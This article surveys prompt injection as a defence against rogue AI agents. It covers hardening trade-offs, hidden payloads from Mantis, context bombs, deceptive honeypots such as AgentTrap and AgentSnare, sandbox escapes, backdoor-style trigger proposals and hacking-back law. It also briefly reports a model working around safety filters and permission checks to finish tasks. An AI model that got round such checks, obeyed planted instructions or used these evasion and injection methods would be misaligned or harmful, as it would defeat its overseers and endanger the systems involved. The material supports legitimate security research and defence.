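# Hardening AI agents against hijacking while keeping a way to stop rogue ones

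## Why defenders might want AI agents to stay hijackable

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act over many steps. Someone gives it a goal, such as finding a cheap train ticket or fixing a bug. The model responds with a request to use a tool, for example to search the web or run a command. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text the model has already seen, and runs the model again. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or a person steps in.

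Much of the text that accumulates in this loop comes from strangers. A web page, an email or a server's reply may contain a sentence that the agent obeys as if its operator had written it. Security researchers call such a sentence a prompt injection. If it makes the agent pursue someone else's goal instead of the operator's, the stranger has hijacked the agent. Developers treat this as a weakness to fix. Hardening is any change to a model or the software around it that makes hijacking less likely to succeed.

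Some defenders take advantage of agents' vulnerability to hijacking by planting text where an intruding agent will read it, so that the agent stops or reveals itself. Hardening agents to protect ordinary users could make the planted text useless, and people who run malicious agents would benefit from hardening that others had done.

### How an agent takes a page for an order

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page about growing tomatoes, and one line of the page tells the reader to forget the summary and tell a joke about pirates. A human assistant would see that the line is part of the page, but an agent may tell the joke. *The distractible LLM*, a newsletter article on prompt injection, gives a similar example in which a user asks a model to check a draft email that asks for a pirate joke. Nothing is at stake there because the same person wrote the request and the draft, but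 an instruction in a stranger's web page could do harm if the agent can send mail or spend money.

The model receives the operator's instructions and the page as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types a database command into a form meant for a name or an address, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent that by sending their own command and the visitor's entry to the database separately, so that it never runs the entry. David C argues that instructions and data can't be separated this way in a language model, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

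Developers label each stretch of text as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself, and train the model to give tool text no authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined what models do with these labels. The researchers wrapped identical neutral passages in five different labels and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which label surrounded a passage. They then ran the classifier on a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% on the classifier's scale for reasoning, and still scored 85% when the whole conversation was relabelled as the user's text, because the way the text sounded outweighed the label. This confusion about roles also predicted whether attacks would work. Across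 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, about 2% succeeded where the classifier found the least confusion and 70% where it found the most.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

In jailbreaking, the user gets around the model's rules, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as fiction. Willison (2024), who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote a post distinguishing it from jailbreaking. In *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, Maxime quotes his test that an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text to untrusted text.

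People use the term "prompt injection" loosely. Ye and colleagues include jailbreaks in which the user's message imitates a source with more authority, and developers often call attacks through chat "direct" injection. Resistance to direct attacks is a poor guide to resistance to indirect ones, which arrive through tools and outside content. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks that the company's automated attacker generated, but it failed more often on indirect attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

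A single break-in can involve both jailbreaking and prompt injection. A criminal jailbreaks a model so that it will attack a company's network, and the company injects text into what the agent reads there to defend itself. The company gains if developers make models harder to jailbreak, but it may be worse off if they also make models resist injected text.

### Three kinds of rogue agent

A rogue agent, in the sense used here, is any agent that defenders need to stop. That covers three quite different situations.

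| Rogue agent | Who controls the model | Who could have hardened it |
|---|---|---|
| Built or misused for attack | The attacker, if it runs on the attacker's machines; the developer, if the attacker rents access | The developer before release; the attacker afterwards, by retraining an open-weight model or adding filters around any model |
| Hijacked | Its legitimate operator and the developer; the hijacker controls only some of the text it reads | The developer and the operator |
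| Acting against its operator | The operator and the developer, for as long as they can still switch it off | The developer and the operator; conceivably the agent, if it can alter its own software |

Attackers already use AI agents. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, probably run by a Chinese state-sponsored group, in which Anthropic's own model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 targets. Anthropic could close the attackers' accounts because they were using the model through its service. It could not have cut off an open-weight model running on the attackers' own hardware, so defenders have the most reason to want a weakness in the model itself when attackers run it that way.

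The danger of hijacked agents is a reason to harden them. *SecPO* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection, cites a coding agent that ran an attacker's code after reading a maliciously worded title. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, with targets ranging from Anthropic's browser agent to an agent's stored memory. Hardening prevents agents from going rogue in this way, so anyone who proposes leaving agents weak has to count the extra hijackings against the proposal.

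The evidence so far of agents acting against their operators is milder. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's test results for two of its models, describes Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters and faulty permission checks to finish its tasks. The operator could still have switched it off. The review also reports that the same release was better at resisting instructions injected through outside text.

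### The dilemma

The argument has four steps. To "believe" a text here means only to act as though it were true.

1. Some countermeasures work only if the agent obeys or believes text from outsiders. (A matter of fact, to test for each countermeasure.)
2. Hardening makes agents obey or believe such text less often. (A matter of fact, to test for each method of hardening.)
3. A rogue agent may inherit the hardening. (A matter of fact, to test for the models that rogue agents run on.)
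4. So hardening can protect rogue agents too. (This follows from the other steps.)

The conclusion is modest. It leaves open how often hardening shields a rogue agent, and whether the harm outweighs the hijackings that hardening prevents.

Some countermeasures clearly depend on an attacking agent obeying or believing what it reads. Tracebit, a company that sells decoys for cloud accounts, hid a short string, which it calls a context bomb, in a fake secret stored on Amazon's cloud. The string requests something that the model's safety rules forbid, such as help with a biological weapon, and an agent that reads it tends to stop working. Lagonsin (2026), in *Tracebit says context bombs can derail AI cyber attacks*, reported that in 152 attack runs with five leading models, a single context bomb cut the share of runs in which the agent gained administrator control from 57% to 5%. The method works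 only on agents that have safety rules, and Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, expects more attackers to use models without them.

Although a context bomb makes the agent refuse, it probably still depends on the agent mistaking text it reads for instructions, unless a separate filter that scans for forbidden subjects stops the agent. An agent that treated the string as data would have no request to refuse. Mantis, the system that *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) introduced, depends more clearly on obedience, because it puts instructions for the attacking agent into a server's replies. Other countermeasures only need to deceive the agent. A fake password works if the agent believes it is real, and most of the 15 techniques in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, a paper on defences against malicious agents, don't involve prompt injection.

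**Does hardening weaken them?** *SecPO* describes the usual aim of hardening as an agent that follows instructions only from trusted sources while still using everything else as information. An agent that met this aim perfectly would ignore planted instructions but could still believe false information planted in what it reads.

Agents have become much less likely to obey injected instructions. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes an early benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which injections succeeded about one time in four against an agent built on GPT-4. By July 2026, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to figures relayed by Schneier (2026) in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The tests differ, so the old and new rates are not directly comparable. *SecPO* offers a cleaner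 comparison. The most successful of three adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defence, succeeded 13.3% of the time against its model and 94.0% of the time against an earlier hardened model.

Attackers can often retry a hijack, while a defender may get only one chance as the agent passes through a network. With 15 attempts, the success rate rose to 2.0% against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, so a defender limited to one attempt would have a lower chance of success. However, these tests used payloads (the planted text) written to serve an attacker. A payload that only tells an agent to stop might do better or worse, and needs its own test.

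Hardening can also fail. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on a larger collection of attacks left agents easier to hijack, probably because a large collection can repeat the same attack many times. *Your AI agent can be compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. Attacks sometimes succeeded against every model. Willison (2026) thinks developers' training makes injection much harder, but even after 6,000 failed attacks on one system, he would not rely on it where a mistake is irreversible.

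Ye and colleagues argue that this patchiness arises because hardened models mostly recognise familiar attacks and still cannot tell where a text came from. If that is right, a defender with unfamiliar wording has some chance of success until that wording appears in training data. A method that taught models to track the true source of text would be far worse for that defender, because it would defeat new wording as well as old.

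A hijacked agent, or one acting against its operator, usually inherits any hardening against hijacking, because it runs on the model the operator deployed. Attackers choose their own models, and there is less evidence about how hardened those are. *RAISED* (2026), another paper on training against injection, tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight Chinese model, and found that injections seldom succeeded on two standard benchmarks even before the paper's own defence was added. An attacker who downloads such a model for its other abilities also gets its resistance to injection. The paper's two main test models, from Google and Nvidia, differed substantially in how easily injections worked on them, so how much resistance an attacker's agent has depends on the model.

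Many attackers will also want to remove a model's safety rules, and a reader of Schneier's post on defensive injection suggested that this might make the model easier to subvert. That is a guess, but an experiment could test it by measuring a model's resistance to injection before and after removing its safety training.

### Possible ways out

This worry dates back to at least 2023, when a commenter in a forum exchange described inputs that make a model fail as a weapon people could use against dangerous AIs, and feared that a general solution to such inputs would let those AIs harden themselves. In a 2026 report on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, the worry is that people who deploy attack agents have strong reasons to add defences, while AI companies' own work makes the underlying models harder to hijack.

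Defenders could accept that hardened agents would ignore planted instructions. On this view, planted instructions are a temporary advantage that defenders should use while it lasts, but it doesn't justify keeping millions of ordinary agents vulnerable. Defenders would keep some of the benefit, because a decoy can raise an alarm even when it no longer stops the intruder. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) cites an earlier Tracebit study in which decoys reliably detected ten leading models attacking a live cloud account.

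Developers could instead aim for selective robustness, where an agent resists hijacking by everyone except those who hold an authorised trigger. This would amount to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour deliberately left or built into the model that appears only when the trigger is given as input. The backdoor helps only if the trigger stays secret and the rogue agent runs on a model that contains the backdoor. An attacker using an open-weight model can choose one that does not.

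The remaining option is to stop agents by methods that don't rely on a weakness in the model, such as closing accounts, withdrawing permissions, or cutting off computing power and network access. Hardening doesn't make these methods less effective, but they require someone outside the agent to have control over its access. The operator of a hijacked agent normally has that control, but for an open-weight model on rented machines, it may lie with a hosting company that doesn't know what the machines are running.

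## Mantis, which plants instructions for attacking agents to read

Dario Pasquini, Evgenios Kornaropoulos and Giuseppe Ateniese of George Mason University described Mantis in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (October 2024) and released the code. Because Mantis depends on the attacking agent obeying its planted instructions, it gives a fair idea of how much defenders could lose when developers harden their models.

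The researchers assumed a defender who can't tell which model drives the attacking agent or what the attacker wants. The defender also doesn't know about the hole in the server that the agent could use, since a known hole would be better patched. But the defender controls the server's replies, which the agent has to read.

### From the decoy to the payload

The defender first sets up decoys beside the server's real services. One is a file server that lets anyone log in without a password, and another is a web login page that is open to SQL injection and displays a database error as a hint. Flaws like these are common in hacking competitions, and language models' training data includes a lot of writing about them, so the researchers expected agents to try the decoys early. Mantis can also add hidden text to the line that gives a service's name and version, to suggest to the agent that the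 service is vulnerable.

Mantis sends no payload until an agent has broken into a decoy, either by logging in to the open file server or by getting past the login page. The researchers made it wait because a visitor who exploits a flaw probably means harm, and because agents turned out to be easier to steer once they had made some progress with an attack.

Mantis then puts the payload into the decoy's next reply. One part gets the model to act on the text, and the other contains the instructions. Since the defender doesn't know which model the attacking agent uses, Mantis uses ordinary language instead of strings tuned to one model, and it picks at random from a pool of phrasings the researchers wrote by hand. Phrasings that fit the agent's existing goal worked better than blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions.

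Mantis hides the payload from people who visit the decoy. It wraps the payload in formatting codes that stop a terminal from displaying it, and on a web page it also puts the payload in a comment, which browsers don't show. The agent still reads the payload because it receives the raw text of the reply. If the first payload fails on the file server, Mantis sends another when the agent lists or downloads files.

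### Passive and active defence

The defender can use the payload for passive defence, to try to stall the agent and waste the attacker's resources, or for active defence, to counter-attack and try to take control of the machine the agent is running on.

For the passive aim, Mantis sends the agent into an endless tree of folders on a fake file server. Each time the agent opens a folder, Mantis creates more folders inside it. The names suggest backups and security certificates, and every listing repeats the hidden instruction to keep looking. The researchers used an old file-transfer protocol partly because it has few commands, which makes it hard for the agent to search the whole tree at once. In their tests, the agents kept going deeper and never turned back.

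The maze can also cost the attacker money. Companies that sell access to models charge by the amount of text, and Mantis can return thousands of folder names in a single listing. The researchers measured what ten rounds in the maze cost with GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. The cost rose with the number of folders, but the size of the increase depended on how the agent's memory worked. One agent put its most recent results back into every prompt and became expensive to run. Another summarised them. A third cut off long text, so the maze cost its operator little. An attacker who knew about the maze could copy the third design.

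For the active aim, the payload leads the agent to run a command that opens a connection from its machine to the defender's. Agents often rejected the command when the payload spelled it out, so the researchers had the agent fetch it separately. Once the connection opens, Mantis runs a test command to confirm that it has control. A person could then take over to gather intelligence about the attacker or shut the attack down.

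*Passive Hack-Back Strategies for Cyber Attribution* (2025) recommends combining passive ways of identifying an attacker with delayed or conditional active responses.

### The 2024 tests

The researchers tested Mantis against the three attacking agents whose code they could obtain. All three came from work on penetration testing, in which someone tries to break into a system with its owner's permission. PentestGPT normally suggests steps for a person to carry out, so the researchers added a second model that turned its suggestions into commands. HackingBuddyGPT handled only one stage of an attack, so they extended it to attempt a complete attack. AutoPenAgent already worked on its own. The main tests ran the agents on OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, except for HackingBuddyGPT, which worked only with OpenAI's models.

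The targets were three practice machines from HackTheBox, a company that hosts vulnerable computers for training. HackTheBox rates all three "very easy", and each had a service with weak or missing password protection. Easy targets made the test harder for Mantis, because an agent that quickly finds the real vulnerability may never try the decoy.

An agent won if it retrieved a secret string from the machine within 30 rounds. The defender won only if the agent failed and the defender achieved its aim. The active aim required a working connection to the attacker's machine, and the passive aim required the agent to still be in the maze when the rounds ran out. In some runs neither side won. The researchers ran every combination of agent, model, target, decoy and aim ten times, except the passive aim with the web decoy, which they covered in a smaller supplementary test. Adding up their main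 results gives the following totals.

| Attacking agent | Agent won, no defence | Agent won, Mantis running | Defender won |
|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT (extended) | 56 of 60 | 7 of 180 | 172 of 180 |
| AutoPenAgent | 53 of 60 | 2 of 180 | 171 of 180 |
| HackingBuddyGPT | 25 of 30 | 2 of 90 | 84 of 90 |
| All | 134 of 150 (89%) | 11 of 450 (2%) | 427 of 450 (95%) |

With the active aim, the defender won 148 of 150 runs using the file server as a decoy and 136 of 150 using the web page. An agent could break into the file server with one easy login. On the web page, agents often mistyped the database command, and some gave up after a few failures and moved on to the real service. The researchers identified this as the main cause of the defense's failures, so most of the agents that escaped had never read a payload, while agents that did read one nearly always obeyed it.

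In a smaller test on two harder machines, the extended PentestGPT agent failed every time even without a defence, so Mantis had no successful attacks to prevent. Mantis still diverted the agent every time.

### A parallel study with downloadable models

*Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (Heckel, 2024), a University of Cambridge master's thesis released the same month, tested a similar defence and included open-weight models. Heckel first checked whether such models could attack anything, using a simple agent with a network scanner, a command line, a library of known exploits and the ability to wait for slow commands. With each model, the agent made three attempts on each of nine HackTheBox machines. It got in on 17 of 27 attempts with GPT-4o, 15 with the open-weight Mistral Large 2 and 8 with Llama 3 405B, which is also open-weight.

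Heckel then added a decoy to the network. It offered remote login but let nobody in, and its greeting to anyone who connected contained the payload. Network scans record such greetings, so the agent read the payload before it had broken into anything.

Heckel compared three kinds of payload. The first was a warning that the agent was behaving maliciously and should stop. The second was an order to run a command. The third was a false suggestion that the decoy had a known flaw, with a pointer to a script for exploiting it. The script would actually have opened the attacker's machine to the authorities. Heckel tried each payload three times on each model, then three more times after warning the agent that scan results might contain a prompt injection.

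| Payload | Llama 3 405B | Mistral Large 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to stop | 0, warned 0 | 1, warned 0 | 0, warned 0 |
| Direct order | 3, warned 3 | 3, warned 3 | 3, warned 0 |
| False lead to a script | 1.5, warned 0 | 2, warned 2 | 3, warned 3 |

*Successes out of three. The half point probably marks a run in which the agent fetched the script without running it.*

Each cell has only three tries, so a payload that works 70% of the time would still succeed in all three about a third of the time. Still, the GPT-4o column is suggestive. The warning stopped the model from following a direct order, but the false lead worked every time. Llama did better against the false lead because it tended to inspect the script after downloading it and ran out of steps before running it.

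Appeals to stop barely worked on any model. The safety rules that context bombs rely on had little effect in Heckel's tests, since neither GPT-4o nor Llama 3 405B refused to carry out the attacks in the first place.

Heckel expected progress against prompt injection to weaken the simpler payloads. As one remedy, the thesis suggests adding trigger sequences to a model after training, an early version of selective robustness that would let a defender disable an agent without sending it any code to run.

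### How newer agents respond

The success rates in both studies are for models that are now two years old. The nearest thing to a retest of Mantis is an observation in *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, June 2026). It describes injections of the kind Mantis uses as "mostly ineffective against modern models and defenses", because agents reliably recognise them, but gives no success rate. Pasquini and colleagues were also presenting a replacement for the old method, which gave them a reason to play it down. But Pasquini was the lead author on Mantis, and the observation is consistent with the low success rates that developers now report for injection in general.

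The replacement puts a file in the decoy that the agent seems to need to finish its attack, and the agent runs it without being told to. This worked in 97.8% of runs across ten attacking agents, six models and three decoys, including on models as recent as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the few failures, the model had declined to start the penetration test. The contrast with injection resembles the GPT-4o results in Heckel's thesis, where a warning stopped the direct order from working but not the false lead.

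The 95% figure in the original experiment combined the chance that an agent reached the decoy with the chance that it then obeyed the payload, which was close to certain in 2024. If agents today still reached the decoy 95% of the time but obeyed only 3% of payloads, the defence would work in about 3 runs out of 100. Repeating the payload, as Mantis does, would help somewhat, unless the first one had already alerted the agent.

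Attackers can also protect their agents without waiting for better models. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, attacked an open-source security agent from a malicious web server, much as Mantis does in its active mode. They tried 14 kinds of injection ten times each, and 128 of the 140 attempts succeeded, in about 20 seconds on average. They then added filters that searched server replies for signs of injection, labelled the replies as data and blocked suspicious commands, with a further check by another AI model. With the filters in place, none of 140 attempts succeeded, and the added delay was about 12 milliseconds.

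That zero is less impressive than it looks, because the filters faced only kinds of injection that the researchers had already collected. New wording might have got past them. Mantis is vulnerable to such filters, though, because its code is public and an attacker can write one for its stock phrasings. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* anticipated this and argued that attackers would often need a person to watch over the agent, which would make attacks slower and more expensive. The filters that Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning built ran automatically, so the added time and expense may be small.

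### What else can go wrong for the defender

Mantis works only if the attacking agent visits its decoy, and attackers are teaching agents to stay away. *Rouxii* (2026) describes a penetration-testing agent that looks for signs of deception. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent correctly identified open-source honeypots (decoy systems) in 97% of cases when given a prompt listing clues to look for, and in 19% without it. Defenders can make decoys that don't match the published clues, but then they have to keep changing them.

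The payload also has to reach the attacker's model. Heckel pointed out that an attacker might run the early scans with an ordinary script and bring in the model only after the break-in. A payload in a greeting would then reach only the script, which can't obey it. Other attackers might use software to extract only the facts they need from each reply, which could remove the payload before the model reads it.

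The payload also has to suit a model the defender hasn't identified. The Mantis paper proposed identifying the model during the attack with LLMmap, an earlier tool by the same researchers, and tailoring the wording to it. But LLMmap works by analyzing a model's answers to questions, and a defender can't question an attacker's agent directly. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues got around this with decoys that require some written text, such as a record of a change to the system, before releasing anything valuable. From these interactions, they identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. They did the analysis after the attack, so tailoring a payload while the agent is still connected would need further work.

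Active defence is also harder when the agent runs its commands inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with little in it worth taking. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) tested decoys that try to extract the attacker's credentials. The counter-attack failed when the model recognised the trick or when a sandbox kept the credentials out of reach. However, many sandboxes can be escaped. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini and colleagues got at least partly out of the agent's environment and into the host machine for 10 of the 12 tools they examined. They also published a safer design that keeps secrets away from the part of the agent that runs commands. This design protects honest testers from hostile servers, but criminals can also use it to protect themselves from defenders.

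Mantis can also attack people who mean no harm. All three agents in the 2024 tests were penetration-testing tools, and a tester with permission to attack a server behaves just as a criminal would. A company that hires a tester and forgets to mention Mantis could end up taking over the tester's computer. Logging in to an open file server is also weak evidence of bad intent, since a researcher surveying the internet might do the same. Heckel's version is riskier, because anyone who scans the network receives the payload. Wasting these people's time is only a nuisance, but it may be a crime to break into their computers.

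### The law on hacking back

In its active mode, Mantis hacks back, which means it breaks into an attacker's computer in response to an attack. The researchers ran their experiments only on isolated machines. Two of Mantis's three inventors have since become more cautious about this mode. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues call it and similar systems "not generally applicable" because they can count as hacking back.

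The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030), which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. It is also a crime under the Act to knowingly transmit "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally cause damage to a computer without authorization. The Act applies to almost any computer connected to the internet, including many outside the country. A defender who used Mantis to look through an attacker's files would seem to commit the first offence, and one who wiped the machine would seem to commit the second.

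The Act exempts lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies but has no matching exemption for private victims. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2017 and again in 2019, would have given some victims a defence against prosecution, but it did not pass.

A defender would have a weak argument that the attacker let them in because the attacker's own agent opened the connection. Someone who opens a booby-trapped email attachment also runs the harmful program themselves, and nobody takes that as permission to enter their computer. The offence of causing damage covers sending the command, even if the defender never logs in.

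British law may reach further. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access that the person knows to be unauthorised, even if they never gain access. On that wording, a defender could commit the offence by serving an active payload to an agent that ignores it.

One practical reason for such strict rules is that attackers often work through machines they have rented or broken into, so the computer at the other end may belong to a hosting company or another victim. Even the folder maze can harm a bystander, because if an attacker runs the agent on a stolen account, the account's owner pays for the wasted text.

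Passive defence is usually legally safer, because the defender only serves text and folders from their own server. But *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* uses "passive" to mean that the aim is to waste the attacker's resources, and the inventors note that a defender could also trick the agent into long, pointless calculations on the attacker's machine. The US statute counts impairing a system's availability as damage, so a payload that tied up the attacker's computer might be unlawful even if the defender never entered it. To avoid that risk, a defender can limit the payload's effects to their own server and leave any entry into the attacker's machine to the authorities, as Heckel envisaged.

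## Honeypots that mislead attacking agents without giving them orders

A honeypot can mislead an attacking agent about how to reach its goal, for example by planting a fake database password. An agent looking for a password will try the fake one in the course of its own attack. Unlike a planted order, this doesn't require the agent to take on a new goal, so planted falsehoods might keep working on hardened agents that ignore orders.

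Pasquini and colleagues compared the two approaches as ways to find out what model an attacker was using. They built a server with a tool that handed out secret keys. One version accepted a connection only if the visitor named its model. Another had no such rule, but its descriptions contained a well-known prompt injection asking the agent to post the model's name to a separate address. Across five models, the connection rule produced the right name in 14 of 15 runs and the injection in none of 30. Agents often responded to the injection, but posted only blanks, placeholders or a false name that the injection had supplied. In the 21 injection runs that the researchers could judge fairly, every agent identified the text as an injection during the attack, and in 12 of them the agent went on to call the server a trap.

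The researchers admit that the line between such a rule and a prompt injection is fuzzy, since both get the agent to do something for the defender. The difference is the agent's reason for complying. The agent named its model because it needed the connection, whereas the request in the injection had nothing to do with the attack. Mantis uses both methods, misleading the agent with decoys and then giving it orders through payloads.

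### AgentTrap's fake endpoints

AgentTrap, which Wang and colleagues described in October 2026, is meant to draw an agent away from a web application's real weak points. It adds sentinel endpoints, addresses that accept requests but play no part in the application's normal use. Ordinary visitors have no reason to request them, but an agent that scans the site will find them.

A language model writes the replies, using the agent's latest request, the earlier exchange and the real state of the application to keep them consistent with each other and with the rest of the site. Early replies reveal little, because a single visit may be just a look around. If the agent keeps probing with more targeted attacks, the replies make the endpoint look increasingly vulnerable. Once the agent seems committed, the endpoint returns a message that privileged access requires an API key, a secret code that identifies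 the account a program is using. The aim is for the agent to find its own key on the attacker's machine and send it. The company that issued the key could then close the attacker's account.

The researchers tested eight publicly available penetration-testing agents, each with two models and three runs per model. The test site had one endpoint with a real SQL injection flaw and one controlled by the defence. These totals are the sums of the individual results.

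| Defence | Agent reached the real target | Agent gave up its key |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 of 48 (95.8%) | – |
| Fixed false reply | 44 of 48 (91.7%) | 0 of 48 |
| Key request after three exchanges | 43 of 48 (89.6%) | 5 of 48 (10.4%) |
| AgentTrap | 38 of 48 (79.2%) | 9 of 48 (18.8%) |

The protection is modest, since attackers still reached the real target in about four out of five runs. Most of it also came from two agents, CAI and PentestAgent, which account for all nine captured keys and six of the eight attacks that AgentTrap prevented. When these two ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the weaker of their two models, they gave up the key in all six runs and never reached the real target. In the other 42 runs, successful attacks fell only from 41 to 38, which could easily be chance. PentestGPT, another agent, succeeded in 5, 2, 6 and 4 of its six runs under the four conditions, with no obvious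 pattern.

The request for the agent's key is the part of AgentTrap closest to a prompt injection, because it works only if the agent hands over something its operator would want kept secret. The three agents that ran on Claude models refused, and another, Strix, kept its key outside the sandbox where its attack tools ran. CAI sent its key even though its instructions told its model to check replies for malicious content, because the request looked like one more step in the attack. Attackers can get a better model or a sandbox, and either would defeat this part of the defence.

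### Keeping a decoy believable

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got much stronger results in *AgentSnare* by building a whole false computer around the agent. They tested four attacking models on 15 tasks from CVE-Bench, a collection of web applications with known real vulnerabilities, which made 60 pairings of model and task. With no defence and three tries per pairing, the attackers succeeded in 29 pairings.

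The researchers first planted 13 fixed tricks, including misleading files, fake accounts and prompt injections. The attackers still succeeded in 29 pairings. Records of the runs showed that agents ignored six tricks because the tricks were unrelated to what the agents were trying at the time. Agents dropped another five after one or two checks, and got past the last two while continuing with an attack that already worked.

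AgentSnare instead generates the decoy as the agent explores it. The application advertises a maintenance login in places attackers routinely inspect, and the login leads to a simulated machine. When the agent opens a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model drafts its contents. Ordinary software checks the draft against a record of everything the agent has seen, and adds it to the record if nothing conflicts. If the file mentions a database, the agent will later find that database with the same name and password.

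With AgentSnare running, no attacker succeeded in any of the 60 pairings, although the real vulnerability stayed open. About half of the agents' actions went to the decoy. Agents claimed to have completed the task 724 times, and 648 of those claims rested on evidence from the decoy. Two existing interactive honeypots, placed behind the same advertised login, left 19 and 13 pairings open to attack.

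The record of past facts seems to account for much of the difference. In a further test, the attacker was a different model and a larger language model wrote the decoys. The attacker succeeded on 6 of 15 tasks without a defence, on 4 when the larger model only answered each command in turn, and on 1 when the software kept the larger model's answers consistent.

AgentSnare and AgentTrap were tested with different attackers and targets, so the gap between their results may not be due only to the quality of their decoys. AgentTrap's test site had a real flaw that agents found almost every time, which gave them less reason to pursue a decoy.

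### Delaying an attacker and stopping one

*Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025) is a framework for comparing decoys across many attackers and networks. A user describes the attacker and the defender as short sets of rules, such as "if a machine contacts a decoy, restore that machine". Perry turns the rules into commands and runs both sides on a network of virtual machines. One of its five networks copies that of Equifax, the credit-reporting company where attackers stole the records of an estimated 143 million Americans in 2017. The copy has 50 machines, and the attacker tries to take data from 48 databases.

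Most of the attackers were scripts that followed a fixed strategy. Passive decoys slowed these attackers but seldom stopped them, because a fast program could try every route, including the false ones. A combination of fake machines, passwords and data delayed a copy of the original Equifax attacker by 49%, but delayed an attacker that already knew the network's layout by only about 2.5%. To stop attacks, the defence had to treat contact with a decoy as an alarm and restore the machine the contact came from, which removed the attacker.

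The researchers also tested an AI agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, against three arrangements of decoys. The agent directed 88% to 92% of its commands at decoys, depending on the arrangement. It stole data in 2 of 10 trials without decoys and in none of the 10 trials with each arrangement. This difference is weak evidence that decoys prevent theft, since the agent usually failed even without them. The wasted commands are better evidence that decoys can occupy an agent, though a current model might waste fewer.

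*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) compares a decoy with an ordinary repair. An agent running on a small open-weight model with 4 billion parameters attacked a mock service that leaked a working key on a debugging page. It stole the protected records in all 20 sessions. In a second set of 20 sessions, Ghifiardi removed the leak, and the agent failed every time. In a third set of 20, the page showed a fake key, and the service cut off anyone who tried to use it. The agent again failed every time, so the decoy prevented no more thefts than the repair did, but it let the service identify the agent and cut it off in 19 of the 20 sessions.

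Placement also mattered. In two earlier sessions with a somewhat larger model, Ghifiardi left the real leak open and put decoys elsewhere. Both times, the agent went straight to the real key and never touched a decoy. In a later test, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key saw the fake one, used it instead and lost its access. Security teams have long assumed that honest users never touch a decoy, but that assumption will become less safe as more honest users are agents.

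Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, used the alarm to divert attackers instead. Before an attack, Claude Opus 4.8 reads the application's source code, predicts where attackers will strike, and designs fake pages and passwords. During the attack, a simple program called a router checks whether each visitor uses a fake password, opens a fake page or sends a recognisable attack to a predicted weak spot. If so, it sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, which holds a fake secret.

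On 40 CVE-Bench tasks, this defence cut successful attacks by an agent running on Opus 4.8 from 26 to 5. The researchers also tested ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies have used in real break-ins. Its successes fell from 20 to none on the same tasks, although nine of the 40 had no valid run with the defence in place. On 20 new tasks, they fell from 15 to none. ARTEX often still found an attack that worked, but it hit the copy.

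This design depends very little on whether the agent believes the decoys. In 28 of the 51 valid ARTEX runs, the router identified the attacker from an attack on a predicted weak spot, so the agent need not have believed any decoy by then. Decoys mattered more when the plan had missed the real vulnerability, because the router then had to identify the agent from an attack somewhere else first.

The router has to keep recognising the same visitor, though. This was easy in the tests because each attacker had its own connection, but a real attacker could come back from a new address and be treated as a new visitor. If the router wrongly flagged a customer, that customer would be stuck using a fake application. Roh and colleagues also didn't test refusing flagged visitors instead, which might have protected the real application just as well.

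### Spotting agents among other attackers

Some honeypots only record who is attacking. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes a deliberately vulnerable server that the researchers put on the public internet to find out how many attackers were AI agents. They added prompt injections to the text a visitor reads after connecting. A conventional attack script can't follow such text, so a visitor that responds to it is probably a person or a language model. The researchers then used reply times to tell the two apart, because a model can read and answer faster than a person.

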